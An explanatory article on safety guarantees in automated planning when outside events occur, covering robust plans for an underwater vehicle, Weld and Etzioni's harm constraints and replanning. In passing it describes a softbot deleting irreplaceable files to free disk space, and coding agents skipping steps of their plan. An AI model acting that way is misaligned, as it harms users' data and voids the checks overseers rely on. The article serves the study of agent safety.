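# Plan-time and execution-time safety: why guarantees made in advance can fail when outside events occur

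## How an outside event can break a plan that was proved safe

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program works out a sequence of actions before a robot or other agent begins to act. Engineers use it for machines that must operate for long stretches without a human operator, such as planetary rovers and underwater vehicles. They can check the plan in advance, and sometimes they can prove mathematically that it reaches its goal without doing damage on the way. But the proof is about a model of the world, and the world can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Chrpa and Karpas, in *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (2026), start from the observation that the environments where such machines work are rarely static.

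Classical planning, the basic form of automated planning, leaves out changes caused by outside events. *Planning with External Events* (Blythe, 2013, dating from 1994) identified its central assumption that a planner can predict, completely and with certainty, the state that follows each action. If that is true, a plan needs no branches, and the agent can carry it out without sensing.

### The parts of a planning task

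*On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) represents a planning problem with outside events as a tuple (V, A, E, I, G).

- V is a set of variables, each with a finite range of values. One variable might hold the vehicle's location, another whether a certain patch of sea is free. A state gives every variable a value, so it is a complete snapshot of the modelled world.
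- A is the set of actions. Each action a has a precondition, pre(a), which lists the values that some variables must have before the agent can take it, and an effect, eff(a), which lists the values that variables have afterwards.
- E is the set of exogenous events, changes that the agent neither causes nor controls. An event has a precondition and an effect just as an action does. It can happen whenever its precondition holds, and the agent has no say in the matter.
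- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal. It fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest open.

γ(s, a) is the state that results when the agent takes action a in state s, in which the variables in eff(a) have their new values and everything else is unchanged. If pre(a) does not hold in s, the agent cannot take the action, and γ(s, a) is undefined. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from I to a state in which G holds. This definition does not involve E, so a correct plan can still fail at the first event.

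In their 2026 paper, Chrpa and Karpas call whatever triggers the events "nature" and treat it as a player with no particular goal. Nature can make any finite number of moves between two of the agent's actions. The model has no clock, and real actions and events take different lengths of time, so any fixed limit on the number of moves would be arbitrary.

### A vehicle, a resource and a ship

The standard example in this literature is an autonomous underwater vehicle that collects samples in waters where ships pass. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilat (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, introduced it, and the 2024 paper by Chrpa and Karpas has a version small enough to work by hand. The sea is a grid, and each cell is free, or holds the vehicle, or holds a ship. The vehicle starts in l-1-1, at one end of a row, and the resource lies in l-1-4. The plan has four actions:

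1. Move from l-1-1 to l-1-2. The precondition is that the vehicle is in l-1-1 and l-1-2 is free.
2. Move from l-1-2 to l-1-3, which must be free.
3. Move from l-1-3 to l-1-4, which must be free.
4. Collect the resource. The vehicle must be in the same cell as the resource.

Without events, checking this plan only requires going through its actions in order. All three cells ahead are free at the start, each move puts the vehicle where the next action needs it, and the goal holds after the fourth action.

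Now suppose there is also a ship in l-2-3, the cell beside l-1-3, and an event that can move it into l-1-3. If the ship moves just after the vehicle reaches l-1-2, the precondition of the second move becomes false and the plan stops. This failure is harmless because the vehicle is intact, the resource is still in place, and the same plan can continue if the ship moves on. In *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas (2024) handle such cases by attaching a "wait-for" condition to each action, so that the agent waits until the condition is true before acting.

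In the harmful version, the ship waits a little longer before moving. The vehicle enters l-1-3, which is still free, and then the ship moves onto the vehicle and destroys it. A destroyed vehicle can't act, so the goal can no longer be reached and the state is a dead end. If the ship waits even longer, until the vehicle is in l-1-4, the ship's move has no effect on the plan.

The ship makes the same one-cell move each time, and only its timing determines whether the result is a delay, a loss or no effect. In the version that ends in a loss, the plan allowed everything the vehicle did, and the cell was free when the vehicle entered it.

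### What a proof of safety promises

A proof that a plan is safe has a conditional form: if the assumptions hold, the plan is safe. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, spell this out for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They separate an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which concerns a model m and the data x that went into its design, from an operational guarantee G, which concerns a real system w in a real environment e. With A for the assumptions and u for the whole combination of w, e, m and x, the connection is

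(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumptions are true of this system in this environment, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. Mathematics can settle the first condition. The second is a question of fact about the world, and no amount of further work on the proof will answer it.

A plan can still succeed when an assumption in its proof turns out to be false. Suppose the proof for the vehicle's plan assumes that the ship stays in l-2-3. If the ship moves after the vehicle has reached l-1-4, the vehicle still collects its sample, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

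Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They found that authors rarely state their assumptions in precise, testable terms, and that assumptions about sensing and perception are often especially vague. They excluded papers without an obvious guarantee, so one would expect assumptions to get more attention in this sample than in the field as a whole.

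### Five ways in which a proved plan can fail

The proof of the four-action plan rests on several assumptions at once, and they can break separately:

1. The proof ignores a modelled event. The ship's move is in E, but the proof only ever looks at A.
2. An unmodelled event occurs. A fishing boat that appears nowhere in the model crosses the vehicle's row.
3. The agent's own action has an unexpected outcome. The vehicle tries to collect the resource and its sampling arm closes on nothing.
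4. The agent's information has gone stale. The last sonar reading showed l-1-3 free, and a ship has entered since.
5. The executor, the part of the system that carries out the plan, departs from it. The steering software takes a detour through l-2-2.

Planners deliberately ignore events that are already in the model because this makes the search for a plan much easier. In Blythe's example, a package has to travel from the Pittsburgh post office to the Seattle post office. A planner called Prodigy, working without events, produced a plan in which a Seattle taxi drives from the post office to the airport to meet the package. The model also contains an event that can move any taxi to the other location in its city, with probability 0.2 in each hour. The plan first uses the Seattle taxi after six hours. The chance that the taxi has moved an odd number of times by then, and so is already at the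 airport, is (1 − 0.6⁶)/2, or about 0.477. The package is at the airport too, but the plan still fails because its next step is to drive the taxi from the post office.

The experiments in the 2024 paper by Chrpa and Karpas give a rough idea of how much this matters. They used a classical planner, LAMA, to produce 18 plans in three test domains without considering events, then checked the plans against the events. Only 8 passed, although every task had a solution that no event could disrupt. The results varied greatly with the layout of the task. Five of six plans passed where ships kept to the middle columns and each vehicle could mostly stay on its own side. Only one of six passed in a variant where the vehicle could avoid ships by diving beneath them, because plans made without considering ships didn't need to include a dive.

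An unmodelled event is harder to catch, because even a proof that covers every event in E misses it. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) presents a faulty controller for a vehicle with an obstacle ahead, together with a valid proof that the controller is safe. The proof succeeds only because the modelled environment never keeps the obstacle stationary, which leaves out an ordinary situation. The paper calls such an environment "friendly", because the model rules out behaviour that belongs to the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work. Every step of the proof is correct, so checking only the logic would not reveal the problem.

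A large literature on fully observable non-deterministic planning deals with unexpected outcomes of the agent's own actions. The model lists several possible results for an action, and the planner prepares for each. Chrpa and Karpas treat exogenous events separately because an event need not follow from anything the agent has just done, and several can happen between two actions. A model that lists every way sampling can go wrong may still omit events involving ships.

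Acting on stale information is an old problem in computer security, known as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw: a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this flaw in language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call. They reviewed by hand 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and judged 56 vulnerable because a later tool call relies on something an earlier call read. In the messaging tasks, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the two calls, partly because the model had to interpret the first result before making the second call. A badly timed change could do harm in any of the 56 tasks, but the number is not an accident rate. Even so, the vulnerability seems to be common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security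 Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes later work that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

The executor may also depart from the plan. For a language-model agent, the plan is often a passage in its instructions, and nothing forces the agent to follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent, SWE-agent, with four language models and eight variants of the plan. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 almost never strayed outside the four phases, but it frequently left some out or took them in the wrong order. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the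 exact rates are probably out of date. Departing from a plan can be sensible, since the study found that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, though following the standard one helped every model. But a safety proof covers only the planned sequence of actions, so it no longer applies once the agent carries out a different one, even if the change was sensible.

### Checking before, during and after

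Any of these assumptions can fail, so the timing of safety checks matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks by when they happen. A check before execution covers the whole plan and can reject it before anything irreversible happens, but the plan must already be complete. A check during execution examines each action just before the agent takes it, or a few steps ahead. This works for an agent that plans as it goes, but it cannot cover actions the agent has not chosen yet. A check after execution examines the record of what happened, which is useful for audits and learning but comes too late to prevent harm. Of the 38 studies, 15 check before execution, 8 during and 6 after, while the other 9 have no definite timing. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow fixed in advance.

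A check before departure would reject the vehicle's four-action plan, provided the model includes the ship. A check during execution would handle the harmless version well, because the vehicle would reach l-1-2, find the next cell occupied and stay where it is. But a check that looks only at the present action would miss the harmful version, because l-1-3 is free when the vehicle is about to enter it. To catch the danger, the check would have to consider what the ship could do next, so it would need a model of the ship, much as the advance proof does.

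Researchers have developed four main approaches from these possibilities.

- Prove first: before the agent acts, the planner looks for a robust plan, one that succeeds whichever of the modelled events occur and whenever they occur, or for a policy, a rule that names an action for every state the agent may find itself in.
- Replan: the agent sets out with an ordinary plan and makes a new one from its current state when an event disrupts the old one, which Chrpa and Karpas warn cannot guarantee safety, since the ship may reach the vehicle first.
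- Check each action: a runtime monitor, a component that observes execution, tests each action against a specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe, and the system blocks or replaces any action that would violate it.
- Combine: engineers prove the plan or controller safe under stated assumptions and then monitor those assumptions during execution, as *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) does for a simulated service robot, and *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) adds a step that tries to repair the task when an assumption breaks.

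## Proving a plan safe before the agent acts

There are two reasons to check a plan before the agent acts. First, some harm can't be undone, such as a ship running over and destroying an underwater vehicle, or the deletion of a file that has no copy. An agent that discovers such harm while acting discovers it too late. Second, actions that each look harmless alone may be dangerous in combination.

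*Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a small industrial example. A machine has to run a process and complete two work actions during it. In the paper's plans, each work action takes 20 time units and heats a component, which must cool before the next work action can start. The component cools in 10 units if the agent waits, or in 2 if it runs a cooldown action. Once the process has been running for more than 50 units, the machine can enter a bad state after a work action.

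Suppose the agent starts the process at time 0, works from 1 to 21, waits for the component to cool, works again from 32 to 52, and ends the process at 55. By time 32, the agent can only overrun the limit or leave the job unfinished, even though nothing was wrong at time 21 and waiting looked cautious. Checking the whole plan reveals this problem before the process starts, when it is still easy to fix. If the agent uses a cooldown action instead of waiting, it can finish the second work action by about time 45.

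### Conditions that the agent must not make false

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, built a safety check into a planner. The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files. Both agents achieve their goals but cause harm, because the goals left out things that the user took for granted.

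Weld and Etzioni considered several ways to describe harm and rejected most of them. With a utility function that ranks every state of the world, the planner must find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. A general temporal logic could express almost any safety rule, but proving that each action obeys those rules is intractable. Engineers could also design the agent's reactions by hand, but they would have to redo the work for every goal and every user's idea of harm. They therefore let users describe harm with only two kinds of constraint.

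The first is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence that the agent must never make false. To protect files that have no backup, the user writes

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

For every f, either a tape copy exists or f is still a file, and the agent must not change that. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the agent's j-th action. Let θ be a substitution that puts particular objects in place of the variables, such as paper.tex in place of f. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

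if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Under a dont-disturb constraint, the agent only has to avoid creating new violations. If a user wants all of Al Gore's files protected from readers and one of them is already readable, the agent can leave that file as it is. A set of dont-disturb constraints therefore cannot contradict itself, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. With ordinary constraints, which require C to be true over some period, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set is consistent.

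The second constraint, restore(C), is weaker. The agent may make C false along the way but must put things right by the end, as when it uncompresses a file to search it and compresses it again afterwards. With G for the goal, the condition is

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

The last part makes an exception for a goal that requires the mess. A user who asks for an uncompressed file should get one. So dont-disturb constraints override the user's goal, and the goal overrides restore constraints. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable files that it cannot back up, it should refuse.

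### The violation test and the four repairs

The planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve its goals and subgoals. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect E of the action with each dont-disturb constraint C. A function called violation(E, C) returns the condition under which the effect would make C false. It returns "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint and "false" if it never does. In between, the answer is a formula. For example,

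violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q

An action that makes P false breaks "P or Q" only if Q is false too.

If the answer is anything other than "false", the planner has four possible repairs:

1. Disavow. If E was already true in the initial state, the action causes no new harm, and the planner can add it.
2. Confront. Some effects are conditional and occur only when a condition S holds. The planner can add the action along with a new subgoal, that S is false when the agent takes it.
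3. Evade. Let R be the formula that violation returned. The planner can add the action if it makes sure that R is false afterwards. It works backwards through the action to find what must be true beforehand, and makes that a subgoal.
4. Refuse. The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

Suppose the softbot considers deleting paper.tex, which has no tape copy. The deletion has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and violation returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The planner cannot disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists at the start, or confront it, because deletion is unconditional. It can only refuse or evade. To evade, it adds an action that archives paper.tex to tape before the deletion.

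Each test is fast once the constraint is in a standard form, taking O(ec) time, where e is the number of basic statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. But the constraints change which plans are available, and Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop searching. If the planner has not yet decided which objects an action will involve, the test may also miss a safe plan, though it won't accept an unsafe one.

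Restore constraints need a different procedure. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then finds the conditions that the plan's actions disturb and adds a cleanup goal for each one that was true at the start. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when crumbs from the counter fall on a clean floor, so the planner applies the same test to the cleanup actions. If it cannot achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and moves to the next.

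This procedure can leave an avoidable mess because its first phase doesn't account for tidiness. If two actions would both achieve the goal but only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may choose that one. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied, which they attribute partly to how easily an agent can reverse most actions in software and kitchens.

All of this depends on the standard assumptions of classical planning, which they list:

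- The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state.
- The agent is the only cause of change.
- Each action happens as a single indivisible step.
- The effects of each action are deterministic and completely predictable.

They also require each action's description to list every change the action makes, so the planner never has to infer side effects from general laws.

### When the user edits the file

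In a constructed example, the softbot archives paper.tex, and a minute later the user adds a page to it. The softbot then deletes the file, and the new page is lost even though the planner ran the right test and chose a sensible repair.

Whether the deletion breaks the formal constraint depends on what written.to.tape means. If it means that the tape holds the current version, the edit makes it false, and the deletion then breaks the constraint. The proof was valid but relied on the false assumption that only the agent changes things. If written.to.tape means only that the tape holds some version, the constraint holds throughout, but the page is still lost.

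The definition of dont-disturb has a deeper problem once other people can act. It compares each later state with the initial state. If only the agent acts, every difference is the agent's doing, so the comparison measures harm by the agent. In a shared world, it also counts changes that other people make. Two more constructed cases show how the definition fails in opposite directions.

In one case, the user deletes their own notes.txt, which has no tape copy, while the softbot is working on something else. The constraint was true of notes.txt at the start and is false afterwards, so under the definition the softbot's plan violates dont-disturb, even if its only action was to print a page. In the other case, the user saves new.tex in a temporary folder after the softbot has started, and the softbot then empties the folder. At the start, new.tex was neither a file nor on tape, so the constraint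 was false of it and the definition doesn't protect it. The planner's first repair gives the same wrong answer because "new.tex is not a file" was true in the initial state, which lets the planner disavow the deletion.

Weld and Etzioni considered a related extension, in which each constraint names the agents it covers, such as "self", one particular user, or "everyone". If a constraint covered "everyone", the agent would try to stop other people from causing harm and would clean up after them. They objected that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away work in progress. It might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

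Naming the agents also leaves open how to tell whose action made a condition false. One natural test is to compare the states just before and just after each of the agent's actions. This test no longer counts the user's deletion of notes.txt against the softbot, it protects new.tex, and it counts deleting the edited paper as harm by the softbot. But to apply it in advance, the planner must know the state of the world just before each action, which depends on what other people have done by then. Weld and Etzioni's paper ends with a list of open questions, and the one they call most important is "how do we weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information?"

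### Bringing uncertainty into the agent's reasoning

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), first presented in 2001, is a direct reply. Pynadath and Tambe used a Markov decision process, a model that gives a reward and the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and whose solution is a policy. They added safety constraints to the model and proved that their algorithm enforces them.

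*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the method in detail and reports a test of it in Electric Elves, a system in which software assistants called Fridays acted for members of a research group at the University of Southern California. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. When a user might be late, that user's Friday had to decide whether to ask the user, wait, or delay the meeting on its own authority. The user's movements are outside events for Friday, and the model includes them as probabilities, such as the chance that the user walks from the office to the meeting room in a given interval.

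Users could add four kinds of constraint:

- A forbidden state is one that the agent must have probability 0 of ever reaching.
- A forbidden action is one that the agent must have probability 0 of taking in a given state.
- A required state is one that the agent must reach with probability 1.
- A required action is one that the agent must, with probability 1, eventually take in a given state.

Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask before acting in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would always answer.

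The algorithm gives every state a value with three parts, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F records whether a violation of a forbidding constraint is possible from that state, N is the set of requirements that the agent is certain to meet, and U is the expected reward. The algorithm starts with the states that violate a constraint directly and works backwards. It rules out an action if a constraint forbids it or if any possible next state is already ruled out. It rules out a state if every action from that state is ruled out. It compares actions by F first, then by N, and by U only if the first two are equal, so the agent never accepts a possible violation in return for a higher reward.

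Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting policy has probability 0 of violating a forbidding constraint exactly when F is false in the starting state. F depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the designers put the chance of a late arrival at 10% and it is really 30%, Friday may make poor decisions, but the safety proof still holds. The proof fails if the model gives probability 0 to something that can happen.

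A policy of this kind would handle the edited paper if the agent can see whether the tape copy is current. After the edit, the policy would archive the file again and delete it only when the copy is up to date. If an edit could occur during the deletion itself, the model would include a possible loss, so the algorithm would rule out deletion in every state.

Under this approach, the agent must avoid any course of action that could end in a forbidden state, no matter who takes the last step, so it doesn't need to determine who caused the harm. Sometimes no policy can meet this requirement. For example, if losing an unarchived file is forbidden and the user might delete one at any moment, the starting state is already ruled out. The agent can detect this from the value of the starting state and tell the user that the constraints can't all be met.

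### Plans that no modelled event can break

A policy requires the agent to recognise which state it is in, and a human supervisor may find a large table of states and actions hard to follow. Chrpa and Karpas instead look for a robust plan, which is a single sequence of actions. With such a plan, the agent needs less information about its surroundings while it acts. People can also check a sequence they already have, such as emergency instructions that must still work in a power cut.

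Their definition keeps track of every state the world could be in before each action. For a set of states S, let δ_E(S) be all the states that any finite sequence of events can produce from S, including the empty sequence. For a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, define

S₀ = δ_E({I})

Sᵢ = δ_E({γ(s, aᵢ) | s ∈ Sᵢ₋₁}) for i from 1 to n

S₀ contains the initial state and every state that events could turn it into before the agent acts. Each later set Sᵢ contains every state that can result from applying action aᵢ to a state in Sᵢ₋₁, with or without events afterward. The plan is robust if pre(aᵢ) holds in every state of Sᵢ₋₁, for every i, and the goal G holds in every state of Sₙ.

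In the earlier example, the vehicle has to get from l-1-1 to l-1-4. Suppose the ship can move only between l-2-3 and l-1-3. S₀ then contains two states, since the ship may already have moved before the vehicle sets out. The first move needs l-1-2 to be free, and it is free in both states. S₁ also contains two states, with the vehicle in l-1-2 and the ship in either of its cells. The second move needs l-1-3 to be free, but the ship is there in one of the two states, so the plan is not robust.

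The plan fails this test because the ship blocks the way in the harmless version of the story. Robustness is therefore a stricter standard than safety. An agent following a robust plan doesn't choose when to take the next action, so it cannot wait for a ship to pass, and even a delay counts as a failure.

Robustness can be checked without comparing whole states. A variable is "affected" before an action if it has different values in different states of the current set. A plan that works without events is robust exactly when no action's precondition contains a variable that is affected before that action, and the goal contains no variable that is affected at the end. In the example, the ship's position is affected from the start, but this matters only when the vehicle needs a cell that the ship can enter.

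Chrpa and Karpas also use a service robot with two hands, which carries items between rooms along a corridor. A fragile item can crack if the robot is also holding something in its other hand, and it can break if a second robot is in the corridor. Picking up a second item saves a trip, so an ordinary planner tends to choose it, and its only fault is that it makes a damaging event possible later.

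### Asking a planner to find the disruption

The sets Sᵢ can become enormous, so Chrpa and Karpas turn the question around. Instead of listing every state, they ask an ordinary planner to find one way in which events could ruin the plan. They call this new planning problem the invalidating task, and they build it as follows:

1. Every event becomes an action that the planner may choose whenever its precondition holds.
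2. The agent's actions remain in their original order. Extra variables record which of them have happened, so that the planner can't skip one or take it early.
3. For every condition that the next action needs, there is a special action that the planner can take only if that condition is false. Taking it achieves the goal of the invalidating task.
4. A dummy action at the end of the plan has the original goal as its precondition, so the same method also detects events that undo the goal.

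The planner now searches for a sequence of outside events that would disrupt the agent's plan. If no such sequence exists, the agent's plan is robust.

In one solution, the vehicle moves from l-1-1 to l-1-2, the ship moves from l-2-3 to l-1-3, and the special action then applies because l-1-3 is not free. In another, the vehicle makes two moves, the ship runs into it in l-1-3, and the third move is impossible because the ship has destroyed the vehicle. The planner needs to find only one solution and may well return the harmless one, so an engineer who sees only the blocked route could underestimate the danger.

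A counterexample is useful because it shows where the plan fails. In the reported tests, it was always shorter than the plan it invalidated. To certify a plan, however, the planner has to prove that no counterexample exists. In general, this is as hard as classical planning, and most planners were not designed to do it.

### A faster test, and what it gets wrong

Chrpa and Karpas therefore give a second method, Algorithm 1, which runs in polynomial time. It keeps a single set f of facts, where a fact is a variable with one of its values, and it lets a variable have several values at once. It uses an idea called delete relaxation: when an event gives a variable a new value, the algorithm adds the new value and keeps the old one. The algorithm begins with f equal to the initial state and repeats these steps for each action in turn, ending with the dummy action that stands for the goal:

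1. Find every event whose precondition appears in f and add its effects to f. Continue until no further event becomes possible.
2. Check the action's precondition. If a value that it needs is missing from f, or if any variable in it has two or more values, report failure.
3. Apply the action. For each variable that the action changes, remove all the old values and put in the new one.

If every check passes, the plan is robust. The table follows the vehicle's plan as far as the second check.

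| Variable | At the start | After adding events | After the first move | Needed for the second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's cell | l-1-1 | l-1-1 | l-1-2 | l-1-2 |
| Ship's cell | l-2-3 | l-2-3 or l-1-3 | l-2-3 or l-1-3 | |
| l-1-2 is free | true | true | false | |
| l-1-3 is free | true | true or false | true or false | true |
| l-2-3 is free | false | true or false | true or false | |

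The first check passes because the first move depends only on the vehicle's cell and on l-1-2, both of which have a single value. After the first move, the algorithm searches for events again and finds no new ones. The second check fails because l-1-3 may or may not be free.

Now suppose the vehicle can dive and the water is deep enough, as in the paper's extended version of the problem, where a ship can hit the vehicle only on the surface. The vehicle dives in l-1-2, passes under l-1-3 and surfaces in l-1-4. Moving underwater requires deep water but doesn't require the surface to be free. The ship's position is still uncertain, but no action in the new plan depends on it. Surfacing requires l-1-4 to be free, and the ship can't go there, so the plan passes every check.

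A plan is robust if Algorithm 1 reports success, but it may also be robust if the algorithm reports failure. The paper shows this with an example in which the ship has limited fuel. Its fuel level is high, low or empty, and each move lowers it by one level, so a ship that starts at high can move at most twice.

Suppose the vehicle crosses the ship's route three cells away from the ship. The ship has only enough fuel for two moves, so the crossing is safe. But the algorithm never removes a value from f because of an event. After the ship's first move, f contains both "fuel is high" and "fuel is low". After the second, it also contains "fuel is empty", but "fuel is high" is still there, so a third move looks possible, and so does a fourth. The algorithm therefore rejects the plan because the ship might be in the vehicle's way. The invalidating task doesn't have this problem, because each move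 in that task uses up fuel.

This error is on the safe side, but it can make the agent reject a good plan. It is hard to know how often this happens. The two methods agreed on all 18 plans tested, but those tests had no limited resource like the ship's fuel, so their agreement is weak evidence about problems that do. The same error seems likely wherever an event uses something up, such as a battery or a supply of parts.

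### Searching for a robust plan

Chrpa and Karpas build the fast test into the search, so the planner extends a partial plan only with actions that pass the test at that point. The planner can also abandon a line of search early if the goal depends on a variable that events have made uncertain and no action can make it certain again. Only an action that sets the variable without first requiring it to have a particular value can do this.

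In a constructed example with the softbot, the user's edit is an event that can happen whenever the file exists and is writable, and it makes the tape copy out of date. Archiving makes the copy current whatever its earlier condition, so it can remove uncertainty about the copy. Deletion requires a current copy.

The plan "archive, delete" fails because an edit can follow the archiving. Archiving twice doesn't help, since an edit can also follow the second copy. If the softbot can make the file read-only, the plan "lock, archive, delete" passes every check, because no edit is possible after the lock and the copy is still current when the softbot deletes the file. Searching for a robust plan leads to this improvement, whereas the violation test of Weld and Etzioni would not have prompted a search for it. However, the plan is safe only if the model includes every relevant event. If the user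 can unlock the file and the model omits this, the page can still disappear.

In the paper's tests, whenever the ordinary planner's plan had failed the check, this search found a robust plan that was two or four actions longer. The guarantee therefore required few extra actions, at least in these small problems, where the detour is often just a dive or a separate trip for a fragile item.

Panjkovic and colleagues use a different kind of search and include time in the model. They look for a plan that achieves its goal and remains safe and executable however the machine and its environment behave. One of their methods encodes the whole problem as a single logical formula. In the other, which did better in their experiments, a planner generates a plan without using the details of the machine, and a separate program checks it. If the plan fails the check, the program finds the shortest opening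 sequence of steps that no choice of timing can make safe and executable. The planner then excludes every plan that begins with that sequence.

Without this, the planner in the industrial example could keep shifting the second work action by a fraction of a unit and proposing the plan again. If each work action always takes 20 units, no timing can make a plan work without a cooldown action, because the second work action either starts before the component is cool or ends after the limit. One failed check can therefore rule out a whole set of plans. The authors prove that both methods return only correct plans and eventually find one if one exists. The proof assumes a known limit on how many internal steps the machine can take for each step of the plan, which they consider reasonable for most practical systems.

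Sometimes no robust plan exists. If the ship's route covers the whole column between the vehicle and the resource, and the vehicle can't dive, every path to the resource crosses the ship's route and fails the check.

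## Replanning after an event disrupts the plan

If every path to the resource crosses the ship's route, a vehicle that requires a robust plan never leaves. A replanning agent sets out anyway and makes a new plan if an event disrupts the original plan.

There is a good case for replanning only when an event disrupts the plan. In *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of how agents keep track of their plans, Fritz (2005) observes that real environments produce many unpredictable events, most of which have nothing to do with the agent's task. Replanning also takes little computation, since the agent deals only with the situation it is in. In tests by Chrpa and colleagues (2020), an underwater vehicle that replanned spent less than a second on planning over a whole mission. A planner that prepared for every outcome solved one of the twelve test problems, in 987 seconds, and none of the others in half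 an hour.

The biggest advantage of replanning is that it can handle events that nobody modelled. Fritz cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's 1977 point that no one can list every condition an action needs in order to work. A replanning agent can manage without such a list. If a fishing boat that appears nowhere in the model enters l-1-3, the vehicle only has to detect that the cell is no longer free, and the planner can look for another route. But the event must change something that the agent represents and can sense. If the boat drops a net and the model has no variable for nets, the state looks the same to the agent, and the vehicle runs into the net.

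In the lecture slides *Planning and Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Chrpa describes a sea trial in which this flexibility helped. One of several underwater vehicles had a faulty depth sensor and couldn't finish its work. The system put the unfinished tasks back on the list and gave them to another vehicle, which completed them. The designers had planned for failed tasks in general, so the cause of this failure didn't matter. But they had not accounted for passing ships, which can cause damage that reassigning tasks can't repair.

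### Which conditions still matter

A replanning agent has to decide when to replan. To do this, it uses execution monitoring, which means checking whether the rest of the plan still works. An agent steering a boat, for example, can then ignore a ship on the far side of the bay but react to one in its path.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes an early method for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. One program, STRIPS, made the plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. STRIPS stored each plan in a triangle table, with a row and a column for each action. The cells recorded which facts each action made true and how long those facts lasted, and the leftmost column held the facts that had to be true from the beginning. From the table, PLANEX could read off a "kernel" for each action, the set of facts that had to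 be true just before it for the plan to work from that action onwards.

Fritz points out that a kernel is the same thing as the regression of the goal, a calculation that works backwards from the goal through the remaining actions. In the notation used earlier, for a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ with goal G,

Kₙ₊₁ = G

Kᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ eff(aᵢ)) for i from n down to 1

Each step removes the facts the action will supply and adds the facts it needs. In a small example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan has two actions: go through the door, then push the box back through it.

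| Kernel | What must be true now | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The box is in room 1 | Stop, because the task is done |
| 2 | The robot and the box are in room 2, and the door connects the rooms | Push the box through the door |
| 1 | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the door connects the rooms | Go through the door |

PLANEX checks the highest kernel first and works down until it finds one that is true, then carries out the matching action and checks again. Suppose somebody brings the box into room 1 while the robot is on its way. Kernel 3 is now true, so the robot stops. If somebody carries the robot back to room 1, kernel 1 is true again and the robot repeats its first action. If the box is now in room 3, no kernel is true and the robot needs a new plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had already described an executor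 that carries out only the part of a plan that the task still requires.

The 1972 version also replaced particular objects in the plan with parameters. In one scenario, the robot intends to push a box under a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX recognises that the second box will serve and goes on with the plan. (The scenario was imaginary, as the robot couldn't close windows.)

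Fritz describes a weakness in the method. If an action never has the effect specified in the model, say because the door is jammed, the same kernel stays true and the robot can repeat the action forever.

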